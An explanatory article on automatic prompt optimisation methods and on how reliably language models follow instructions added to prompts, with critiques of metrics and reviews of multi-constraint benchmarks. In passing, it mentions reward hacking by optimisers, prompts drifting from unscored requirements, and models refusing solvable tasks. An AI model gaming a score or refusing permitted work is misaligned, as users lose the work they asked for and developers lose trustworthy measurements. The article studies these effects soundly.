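# Why language models often fail to follow optimised prompts, and how this limits control by prompting

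## How automatic prompt optimisation works

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called a prompt. A prompt usually contains a description of the task, some rules, perhaps a few worked examples, and then the question itself. Automatic prompt optimisation methods use a second language model to write the instructions. That model proposes new wordings, the first model tries them on practice questions, and the wordings that score best are kept for the next round. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats prompt design as a search problem guided by performance on the task.

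Automatic prompt optimisation is appealing partly because people who build on language models often have little but the prompt to adjust. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* that these people often reach the models only through an online interface, so they cannot change the internals. It is also hard to guess which wording will work. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three openings for school arithmetic problems on Google's PaLM 2-L. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% correct answers and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which roughly combines the other two, gave 49.4%.

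### The objective

The model that receives the prompt and does the task is the target model. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout. The optimiser is the model, with the procedure around it, that proposes and selects new prompts. One model can play both parts, though developers often pair a strong optimiser with a cheaper target. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, write the aim of the search as

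$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}\,[\,s(M, p, x, y)\,]$$

Here *M* is the target model, *p* a candidate prompt, *x* a question from the training examples and *y* its correct answer. The score *s* might be 1 when the target's answer matches *y* and 0 otherwise, in which case the expectation is the share of training questions that the target gets right. The search looks for the prompt that maximises this share. No method can try every prompt, so in practice an optimised prompt is the best one the search found.

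A rollout is one run of the target model, or of the system built on it, on one task item with a candidate prompt. Trying 20 prompts on 50 questions takes 1,000 rollouts, and most methods set a fixed limit on the total. A prompt can do well on the practice questions by luck, so careful researchers divide the data. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used half of its optimisation examples to find failures and the other half to choose among the revised prompts, and kept a separate test set for the final measurement.

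The formula does not measure whether *M* does what *p* says. A prompt that the target model ignores can get the same score as one that it obeys to no effect. Separating these cases requires a second quantity, adherence, which is the share of cases in which the target model does what a given instruction in its prompt says. Adherence is easiest to measure for a verifiable instruction, where a simple program can check whether the model complied. Ma and colleagues used the instruction to include the word "Alright" in the response, which a text search can detect. Checking a rule about manner, such as "challenge the user gently", requires judgement.

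### One round on a small task

Ma and colleagues ran several prompt optimisation methods under the same settings on an object-counting task, using GPT-4 as the optimiser model and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat as target models. All three models are now obsolete, but a round of optimisation still works in much the same way.

Suppose the current prompt tells the target to count the objects in a sentence and give the total. One question (invented here, in the style of the task) reads: "I have a flute, a fridge and three trumpets. How many objects do I have?" The target answers three, but the correct answer is five, so the question is added to the set of errors, from which the procedure draws four examples.

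In the next step, reflection, the optimiser reads failed answers and proposes causes for them. Ma and colleagues used a template to give GPT-4 the current prompt and the four errors, and to ask for three reasons why the prompt could have led to them. GPT-4 often replied that the target does not count "a" or "an" as one. That fits the example, since leaving out the flute and the fridge gives three. But another explanation in their data fits too, which is that the target counts kinds of object (flute, fridge, trumpet) instead of individual objects. The optimiser has to choose between these explanations using only the answer and any working the target showed.

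GPT-4 then writes two new versions of the prompt. One might add the rule "Count 'a' and 'an' as one." The target model runs the new prompts on the training questions, and the procedure ranks the prompts by score and keeps the best five for the next round. Those five yield ten new prompts, so if each new prompt runs on all 50 training questions, a round takes 500 rollouts. The search stopped after ten rounds, and the test used another 200 questions.

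### How the main methods propose prompts

Prompt optimisation methods differ more in how they find changes to a prompt than in what they aim to achieve. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a broad class of these methods using the same three steps: propose a change based on feedback, apply it, and decide whether to accept the result.

The simplest approach works from correct examples, without using the target model's errors. In APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, a model is given a handful of questions with their correct answers and generates many guesses at the instruction that would have produced those answers. The target model tries each instruction on a small subset of the data, and only the promising ones are tested further. The method can then resample,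 generating new wordings close in meaning to the best so far. Zhou and colleagues found that resampling improved the pool as a whole but the top instruction tended to stay the same, and they switched resampling off by default.

APO, which Pryzant and colleagues also call ProTeGi, introduced the explicit reflection shown in the worked round above. It runs the prompt on a batch of 64 examples, sorts the errors into groups of four, and has a model write four criticisms of the prompt for each group. Pryzant and colleagues call these criticisms "gradients", after the quantity in calculus that shows which way to adjust a number to reduce an error. A second step edits the prompt once per criticism, and a third adds two paraphrases of every edited version. This produces too many candidates to test in full, so the selection step runs more trials on those that have scored best so far. The best four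 go on to the next round, for six rounds in total. On four classification tasks, the resulting prompts beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average.

At each step, OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives the optimiser the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order, plus three sample questions. The optimiser then writes eight new instructions intended to score higher, without any written criticism explaining why one instruction beats another. The best instruction found with PaLM 2-L for the arithmetic problems was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which scored 80.2%. A language model cannot take a breath, so the gain is unlikely to come from carrying out that part of the instruction.

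*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the gradient metaphor to systems with several parts; a version appeared in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025). Working backwards from the target's answer, a model criticises the answer, then receives the prompt, the answer and that criticism and explains how the prompt should change. A final call rewrites the prompt accordingly. On object counting, with GPT-4o giving the feedback and GPT-3.5 as the target, twelve iterations on three examples each raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt contained little more than "Think step by step", while the final one listed specific actions for the target to carry out, which were to list each item with its quantity, add up the list, and double-check the count.

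MIPROv2 is an optimiser in DSPy, a widely used framework for building software out of language-model calls. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its predecessor, MIPRO. MIPROv2 first runs the system on training questions and keeps the successful runs as worked examples. A language model then drafts candidate instructions from summaries of the data and the program, along with some of those examples. Finally, a statistical model searches for the best combination of instructions and examples, using the scores of combinations already tried to choose the next. By default, according to DSPy's documentation, each trial tests a combination on 35 validation items, and every few trials the leading combination gets a full evaluation. All the instructions are written before the search begins, so trial results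 affect which instructions are chosen but not their wording. According to DSPy's overview, a simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes.

The worked examples in MIPROv2 show the task done successfully, but they may not follow every instruction in the prompt, because a model can reach the correct answer while following only half of it. An instruction-following demonstration, by contrast, is a worked example that carries out every instruction, one after another.

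### GEPA and its rollout claim

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined reflection with an evolutionary search. GEPA (the name stands for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at the start holds only the original, and repeats the following steps until the rollout budget runs out:

1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the system with it on a small batch of training items, recording the reasoning, the outputs, the score and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message.
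3. Have a reflection model read these records and propose a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch and discard it unless the score has improved.
5. Evaluate a prompt that passes on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set. To choose which candidate to refine at each step, it records which ones achieve the highest score on each validation item. It drops any candidate that another matches or beats on every item, then picks at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of items on which each has the highest score. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves items the others fail. With the small open model Qwen3 8B as the target, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points on four tasks, against 6.1 points for always refining the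 current best prompt.

GEPA became well known for the claim that it outperforms reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a training method that changes the target model's weights, and gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, three to thirteen times fewer. The figure of 35 counts only the rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best prompt, which was 678 in the most favourable case. That case was IFBench, a test of instruction following, where GEPA also gained least, rising from 36.9% to 38.6%, while GRPO fell slightly below the starting point. On the competition problems of AIME-2025, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. GEPA still had the higher average across all six tasks, 54.9 to 48.9, so the result holds up well enough, but the 35-fold reduction comes from one favourable task and is not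 typical. GEPA used most of its rollouts to validate candidate prompts rather than to learn from errors.

GEPA also did better than the older optimisers. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, the six-task average rose from 53.0 to 58.7 under MIPROv2, to 59.1 under TextGrad and to 65.2 under GEPA. Earlier work had often found that good examples help more than good instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to GEPA's design and to language models' improved ability to reflect and to follow instructions. GEPA's prompts rely heavily on the ability to follow instructions. For one step of a question-answering system, GEPA expanded a one-line instruction into a page of rules, including not to paraphrase the original question and to aim the search at what the first retrieved document left out.

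The method is still used, now with much stronger optimisers. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) ran it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Its reflection template gives the optimiser the current prompt and ten examples, each with the input, the target's response and the reward. The template doesn't list which instructions the target followed, so the optimiser has to infer this from the responses. A developer could supply that information as written feedback, which DSPy's version of GEPA accepts alongside the score, but someone would first have to write a check for each instruction.

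### The chain behind a gain

When an optimiser improves a prompt by adding an instruction, five things have to go right:

1. The optimiser finds the real cause of the errors.
2. It writes an instruction that addresses this cause and suits the target model.
3. The target model follows the instruction.
4. Following it makes the answer better.
5. The score registers the improvement.

Wordings like "take a deep breath" are an exception. A search guided only by scores can find a phrase that helps for unknown reasons, without diagnosing an error or relying on the model to obey an instruction. But methods that reflect on errors propose rules and procedures, which help only if every step works, from diagnosing the error to the model following the instruction.

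Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work. The diagnosis can be wrong, as Ma and colleagues suspected of much of the feedback they collected. The target can follow the prompt exactly, listing every object with its quantity, and then add up the quantities incorrectly. There may be little headroom, which is how much a better prompt could still raise the score for a given model and task. The score also covers only what its designer included. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), for example, reports that optimisers move prompts away from a format restriction and towards open reasoning.

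The third link differs from its neighbours because the target's weights are fixed, so the optimiser can influence it only through wording. A break there also distorts what the optimiser can learn about the other links. Suppose an instruction would add ten points to the score if the target always followed it, but the target follows it in a random 30% of cases and otherwise behaves as before. The measured gain is then about three points, or one or two more correct answers on 50 training questions, and a selection step could easily discard the instruction as useless. If the instruction survives, the old errors still appear in the next batch, and the optimiser may attribute them to the lack of a rule that the prompt already contains, as GPT-4 did with the rule about "a" and "an".

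## Testing whether a model follows an instruction added to its prompt

A target model's answers rarely show whether it followed a new rule. A model that applies "Count 'a' and 'an' as one" and a model that ignores it can both answer five. To avoid this problem, Ma and colleagues (February 2024) added verifiable instructions that were unrelated to the task. The percentages they measured are now out of date, but the design is still worth studying because it tested adherence inside prompts that an optimiser had produced, and because its flaws show what a better test would need.

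### The insertion experiment

Ma and colleagues took the prompts from the start of an APO search (step 0) and from each of its first four steps. They asked GPT-4 to insert one of two instructions at an appropriate position in each prompt. One instruction required the model to include the keyword "Alright", and the other required it to copy out the input unchanged before answering.

In the four printed examples, GPT-4 put the new sentence straight after the opening one. Llama-2-70B-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo then ran the original and altered versions of each prompt on the 50 training questions. The two tasks were object counting and navigation, in which the model reads a list of moves and decides whether they lead back to the starting point.

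Three metrics summarise the outcome. In slightly simplified notation, let $N$ be the number of prompts at a given step, $D$ the set of training inputs, $p_i$ an original prompt and $p_i'$ the same prompt with the insertion. The Average Following Rate (AFR) is plain adherence:

$$\text{AFR} = \frac{1}{N\,|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{x\in D} F(x, p_i')$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the target model follows the inserted instruction on input $x$, and 0 otherwise.

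The other two metrics deal with whole prompts. Let $G_i$ be 1 if the model followed the insertion in $p_i'$ on at least one training input. Let $A_i$ be 1 if $p_i'$ produced more format errors than $p_i$, and let $B_i$ be 1 if it produced a lower score. The Following-related Format Error Rate (FFER) and the Following-related Error Rate (FER) are then

$$\text{FFER} = \frac{\sum_i G_i A_i}{\sum_i A_i} \qquad\qquad \text{FER} = \frac{\sum_i G_i B_i}{\sum_i B_i}$$

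In words, FFER takes the prompts whose format errors rose and gives the share of them on which the model followed the insertion at least once. FER does the same for the prompts whose score fell. The results, in per cent, were:

| Target model | Metric | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | AFR | 52.1 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 24.5 |
| | FFER | 95.2 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
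| | FER | 80.4 | 65.4 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AFR | 26.7 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
| | FFER | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |
| | FER | 60.0 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 63.4 | 60.8 |

Llama-2's adherence was below 50% at every step except the starting one, and it ended at less than half its initial level. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that the model struggles to follow new guidance as prompts grow longer or already contain a lot of guidance. GPT-3.5's adherence stayed below 30% until the last step, which they attributed to a weaker ability to follow instructions combined with a higher tolerance of long prompts.

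The results do not establish either reading. The experiment did not isolate the effect of length, because prompts from different steps also differ in wording and content. Each figure also averages four settings (two instructions on two tasks). An average of 27% could mean that GPT-3.5 followed each instruction about a quarter of the time, or that it followed one in 54% of cases and the other never, and these two problems would need quite different remedies.

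### Why a high format metric proves little

Ma and colleagues concluded from FFER values of 83% to 100% that new guidance significantly increases format errors. They suggested that the models may shift attention away from existing instructions while following a new one. This may be true, but FFER is a poor test of it.

FFER leaves out every prompt whose format errors did not rise. Suppose the insertion causes one extra format error on only one of ten prompts. If the model followed the insertion even once with that prompt, FFER is 100%. It would also be 100% if the insertion caused many format errors on all ten prompts and the model followed it at least once with each, so FFER does not measure how often format errors increased.

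The phrase "at least one" causes more trouble. If the model follows an insertion with probability $a$ on each input, and the inputs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 inputs is

$$1-(1-a)^{50}$$

Adherence of 1% already gives 39%, adherence of 5% gives 92%, and adherence of 30% gives a figure indistinguishable from 100%. Under these assumptions, FFER would be close to its maximum even if following the insertion were unrelated to the format errors.

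In an invented example, a model follows the insertion on 15 of 50 inputs, and 12 answers that previously had the right format no longer do. If 11 of those 12 are among the 15 on which the model followed the insertion, following and format errors clearly tend to occur on the same inputs. If only 4 are, the overlap is about what chance would produce. $G_i$ and $A_i$ are both 1 for this prompt in either case, so FFER does not distinguish the two.

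The FER results, however, partly support Ma and colleagues. If every prompt had adherence near 30% and the inputs were independent, FER would also be close to 100%, for the same reason, but it ranges from 48% to 86%. Adherence must therefore have been very uneven, with some prompts, or perhaps entire settings, in which the model never followed the insertion on any of the 50 inputs, and others in which it often did. If complete failure was that common, an FFER near 100% is no longer automatic. At step 2, for instance, GPT-3.5 had followed the insertion at least once with all the prompts whose format errors rose, but with only about half of those whose score fell. Some link between following the insertion and format errors therefore seems likely. Establishing it would require the same share for the prompts whose format errors did not rise, which Ma and colleagues do not report.

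The FER values also suggest that a sentence can make a model's answers worse just by being in the prompt, which Ma and colleagues do not discuss. For between a third and a half of the prompts whose scores fell with GPT-3.5, the model had never carried out the added instruction.

### An instruction that contradicts the prompt

The optimised prompts already told the model how to answer. A typical navigation prompt ended by asking it to output `{"answer": "A"}` if the moves lead back to the start and `{"answer": "B"}` if they do not. A strict reading of that request rules out adding the word "Alright" or a copy of the question. The printed examples show how the models responded.

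In one example, Llama-2 had to track five turns and two moves of seven steps each, which cancel out. With the original prompt, it gave the correct `{"answer": "A"}`, followed by an explanation. With the instruction to repeat the input, it copied the question and then wrote "B. False", which was incorrect and in the wrong format. In another example, the keyword instruction led it to open with "Alright, let's navigate!", abandon the required format again, and change a correct answer to an incorrect one. GPT-3.5 also lost the format when it had to include the keyword, writing a sentence that began with "Alright" and ended with "the answer is B". The letter was correct, but a program looking for the required object would not have found it.

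In a fourth example, by contrast, GPT-3.5 repeated the question and then gave its answer in the required format, so it is possible to follow both instructions. However, its answer changed from A to B. The caption presents B as correct, but the moves are seven steps out and seven steps back, so the correct answer is A.

A model facing such a conflict can keep to the old rule, obey the new one, or find a reply that satisfies both. Keeping to the old rule counts as a failure to follow instructions under AFR, while obeying the new one counts as an error under the format check. The experiment therefore partly measures how the models settle conflicts, to an unknown extent. This could even reverse which model appears to follow instructions better. In the printed examples, Llama-2 habitually adds an explanation after its answer, where an "Alright" fits easily, whereas GPT-3.5 returns only the object.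 Part of GPT-3.5's low adherence might come from following the format rule *more* strictly than Llama-2 did.

### What a sounder test needs

Inserting only instructions that the rest of the prompt permits can still make a model worse at its task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) let a model solve a problem, extracted constraints that its successful answer already met, such as its length or a word it contained, and then set the same problem again with five of these constraints attached. The first answer showed that the task and the constraints were compatible, but success still fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust of the 21 models, solved 91.4% of the problems again, and two of the five models with 32 billion parameters solved fewer than three quarters.

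It is less clear how much of that loss comes from the constraints. Qi and colleagues also ran a control in which they padded the problem to the same length without adding any constraint. Qwen3-32B then solved 95.5% of the mathematics problems it had solved before, against 91.3% with the constraints. They call the 4.5-point drop under padding negligible, but it is about half of the 8.7-point drop under the constraints. They also retested only the problems that the model had solved the first time, so they could count answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. Any change to a prompt flips some answers both ways, so a test that counts only the losses will show harm even when accuracy has not fallen overall.

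The test therefore needs two controls, the unchanged prompt and the same prompt with neutral text of the same length as the instruction. Everything else should stay the same. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) used a template that changes only the opening instruction line and keeps the question, format rule and closing cue fixed, so a difference in behaviour can come only from that line. This advantage was lost when GPT-4 was free to choose where each insertion went, because the position could then also affect behaviour.

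Controls are most useful when the analysis compares the same items before and after a prompt edit. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) call an item a recovery if it goes from incorrect to correct after the edit, and a regression if it goes from correct to incorrect. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions, the net change is $R-G$ and the churn is $R+G$. They used GPT-5 to optimise prompts for two small target models. On a test of 49 questions about the legal rule against hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini gained one correct answer overall, with seven recoveries and six regressions. GPT-4o-mini lost one, with eight recoveries and nine regressions. The churn was therefore 13 items for GPT-4.1 Mini and 17 for GPT-4o-mini, although the accuracy figures alone would suggest that the new prompts did almost nothing.

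Pairing also gives a simple test of whether a net change could be due to chance. If an edit had no systematic effect, each changed item would be as likely to be a recovery as a regression. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini had twelve recoveries and two regressions, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. A split of seven to six is consistent with chance.

Average adherence can also hide opposing effects on individual prompts. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gave Qwen3 models 541 prompts with checkable constraints, once with the built-in reasoning mode on and once with it off, and changed nothing else. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied changed by 0.55 percentage points, or three prompts, but about 55 prompts switched between pass and fail. Reasoning tended to help with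 constraints on the overall plan of an answer and to hurt where exact local form mattered.

Some of this switching would happen even with an unchanged prompt, and running that prompt several times shows how much to expect from noise alone. Senthil Kumar repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and the difference between the two modes shifted by up to 0.55 points, as much as the whole effect for the 14-billion-parameter model. Small samples also add uncertainty. With 50 inputs and adherence around 30%, the 95% margin of error for a single prompt is about 13 points in either direction.

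A test that uses only one wording of an instruction can be misleading, even if it is repeated many times. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared logically related ways of demanding an exact count. One phrasing with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points relative to a plain positive instruction, while another phrasing of the same kind made little difference. Among the positive wordings, compliance was 6.7 points lower with a longer version and 18.2 points lower when the target of the instruction came later. Differences of that size are as large as most of those between steps in Ma and colleagues' experiment, which used one wording for each insertion.

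Finally, tests need to record adherence separately from task score. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction removed 30.2% of the procedural failures that remained after stating it once, with no change in overall accuracy. An optimiser that scores prompts only on accuracy would discard the repetition. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared consecutive prompts from real optimiser edits and found that inserting phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with lower scores on mathematical tasks. Without a record of adherence, we can't tell whether obeying these rules lowered the scores, or whether the models ignored the rules and the extra text interfered with the task.

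Put together, a sound version of the insertion experiment might run like this:

1. Take an optimised prompt and prepare it in four forms: unchanged, with a neutral sentence, with a compatible verifiable instruction, and with an instruction that contradicts an existing rule.
2. Write each of the two instructions in three wordings, and place them at fixed positions.
3. Run every version on the same 50 items, five times each.
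4. For every answer, record separately whether the model followed the insertion, whether the format is valid and whether the answer is correct.
5. Compare each item with its counterpart under the unchanged prompt and under the neutral sentence.

The difference between the results for the compatible and contradictory instructions then measures the effect of conflict, which Ma and colleagues could not isolate. A table comparing instruction following with format errors for each item replaces FFER. This table would still show only an association, since the items on which a model follows an instruction may be easier in other ways. The procedure takes 2,000 rollouts for one prompt, slightly more than GEPA's smallest budget for an entire search, which may be one reason developers do not run it routinely.

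### The nearest modern equivalent

There appears to be no published replication of the insertion experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). Coding agents read a configuration file at the start of each session, and this file works much like a standing prompt. McMillan added one instruction to the file, telling the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, and used a program to check each function in the resulting code. The study covered 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 50 sessions per condition.

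It meets several of the requirements above. Without a configuration file, the agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so every later occurrence was a response to the instruction. The statistical model also allowed for similarity between functions from the same session, a kind of dependence that the "at least one" metrics do not account for.

When the instruction was near the top of a 250-line file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6 in 54.9%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of the software, and its figure counts only the sessions in which it produced code. These figures are not comparable with those for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, because an agent in a long session has to apply the rule to up to two dozen functions, whereas the older models had to follow it once per answer. Still, capable models of early 2026, since replaced by newer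 ones, could miss a trivial, unambiguous instruction roughly a fifth to nearly half of the time.

McMillan also varied conflict on its own. In some conditions, a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Sonnet 4.6 followed the original instruction in 64.1% of functions with this contradiction and 63.7% without it, which counts against the idea that any contradiction lowers adherence. Conflict may still have lowered adherence in the older experiment, because McMillan's instruction came with a reason (an internal code audit) and conflicted with a style rule, while "Alright" conflicted with the rule that defined a valid answer.

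The coding task affected adherence far more than anything McMillan changed in the files. Given the same instruction, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 84.4% of functions when building a button component and to 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. Adherence on one task is therefore a poor guide to adherence on another, and an optimiser that moves a working rule from one prompt to another cannot assume that the target model will still follow it.

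## How adherence falls as a prompt gains instructions

McMillan's coding agents had only one rule and still failed to follow it in many functions. Optimised prompts, like GEPA's page of rules, usually contain many, because an optimiser that reflects on errors tends to add a rule for each new error. A target model may follow each rule most of the time but rarely follow all of them in one answer.

Suppose a model follows each of $k$ instructions with probability $p$, and following one has no bearing on following another. The probability that it follows all of them, or joint success, is then

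$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

If $p$ is 95%, a model given ten instructions will follow all of them 60% of the time, and a model given twenty will do so 36% of the time. To follow all twenty 90% of the time, the model would have to follow each one 99.5% of the time.

Joint success depends heavily on whether failures are independent. If each of twenty rules is followed in 95% of answers, the share of perfect answers could range from 95%, when all the failures fall in the same answers, to zero, when every answer breaks exactly one rule. In practice, failures cluster somewhat, which raises joint success above $p^k$. But $p$ often falls as a prompt gains rules, which lowers joint success.

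### IFEval and IFBench

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes IFEval (2023) as the first benchmark to measure instruction following. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three verifiable constraints, such as a word count. The constraints come in only 25 types, and models became good at those types without improving as much on others. IFBench (2025) therefore introduced 58 new types, in 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

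*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now score close to 100% on IFEval. IFBench remains harder. When the researchers tested seven open-weight models on it with built-in reasoning switched off, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B. Reasoning would probably raise these scores, since it lifted Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on a related test by the same researchers.

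Neither benchmark uses more than three constraints per prompt, so a high score on either is weak evidence of how well a model follows a page of rules.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) introduced Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. A program checked each constraint, and an answer counted as a success only if it met all of them. One prompt asked for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

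Joint success fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, at six for Claude Opus 4.7 and at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other twelve models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Adherence to individual constraints fell more slowly. Averaged over all models, it closely followed

$$\text{adherence}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each additional constraint reduced adherence to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of answers.

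For some models, adding constraints even reduced the number they met. Claude Opus 4.7 met an average of 5.3 constraints out of eight (66.3%), but 4.4 out of ten (44.0%). Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.2 out of seven to 2.8 out of twelve. An optimiser that adds useful rules to an already crowded prompt could therefore reduce its control over the answer.

The average correlation between failures on two constraints in the same answer was only 0.067, which Vasileva describes as nearly independent, but weak correlations add up over many constraints. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints. If its failures had been independent and equally likely for every constraint, it would have met all six in 40% of answers, but it did so in at least 50%. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, an answer with the wrong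 number of sentences breaks both a rule about the sentence count and a rule that the first letters of the sentences must spell a given word.

The exact thresholds depend partly on the test's settings. Most models had 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) for their output, and some used much of that on reasoning. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five with a higher limit. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable tasks were refusals. The checking program was also sometimes wrong. For one constraint, which asks for a list in the correct order, about 27% of the answers marked as failures that Vasileva sampled were correct.

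### Six rules or forty?

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) advises developers to redesign a prompt once it reaches roughly 40 simultaneous instructions. This seems hard to reconcile with Vasileva's test, in which the best model's limit was about six.

Eliav asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or forbade a particular word. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule, and its last row gives the formula's prediction for $p = 95\%$.

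| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| $0.95^k$ | 59.9 | 35.8 | 12.9 | 1.7 |

With 40 rules, between 69% and 91% of essays broke at least one, so the models could not reliably follow that many. Eliav considers rewording no longer worthwhile at roughly 40 rules, because every model's adherence is falling steeply by then and almost no answers will be perfect by 80. Vasileva sets the limit at the number of rules where joint success drops below 50%, which is between 10 and 20 for the two Qwen models and between 20 and 40 for the other three.

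The rest of the gap comes from the difficulty of the rules. Most of Eliav's rules concern a single word, and Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules corresponds to following each one about 99.4% of the time. Vasileva's models met only about 71% of constraints even when given just one, and correctly stated the exact word count of their own text in only 22% of attempts. No single number of rules can therefore serve as a limit. A developer who knows how often the target follows each rule in a prompt of similar length can use $p^k$ to roughly estimate how often it will follow all of them.

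The table also shows that such an estimate can be too optimistic if it is based on a shorter prompt. Qwen 27B stays close to the formula for $p = 95\%$ up to 20 rules and falls somewhat below it at 40. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept its initial rate of following each rule 99.4% of the time, about 77% of its essays with 40 rules would have been perfect, but only 24% were. One possible reason is that all the required words have to fit into an essay of limited length, so each additional word makes the others harder to place.

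### Strong and weak models under heavy loads

Goldstein and colleagues, writing in October, tested newer models and used a more forgiving measure. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model drafts a document from an outline under up to 80 constraints. Most constraints apply to only one section, such as a requirement to write it in German or include a certain table. The score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so breaking one in twenty lowers it only a little.

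GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 across the tasks with an outline, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 0.95. On short documents, GPT-5.5 fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 between the lightest load and the heaviest, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Goldstein and colleagues also looked at sections that kept the same number of constraints while other parts of the document gained more. Each step up in load lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Weak models therefore follow a rule less reliably when unrelated rules are added, which is a concern for developers who pair a strong optimiser with a cheap target model.

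Even a model with a high score can still often break at least one constraint in a prompt. If it has a 96% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it meets all of twenty only 44% of the time. Some scores are probably too high, because a language model judged whether answers met the constraints on content, lists, tables and code. When checked against human annotators, this judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers they had rejected.

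Models with similar averages differed in which constraints they failed. Most frontier models did well on the outline, the number of emojis and the required content, but their scores on tables, lists, code and letter case varied more. Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on code, while three other frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.94 on the tasks with an outline, slightly below GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.8. These models are among the most recent in the four studies, but LIFT-Bench does not measure how often they follow every rule at once.

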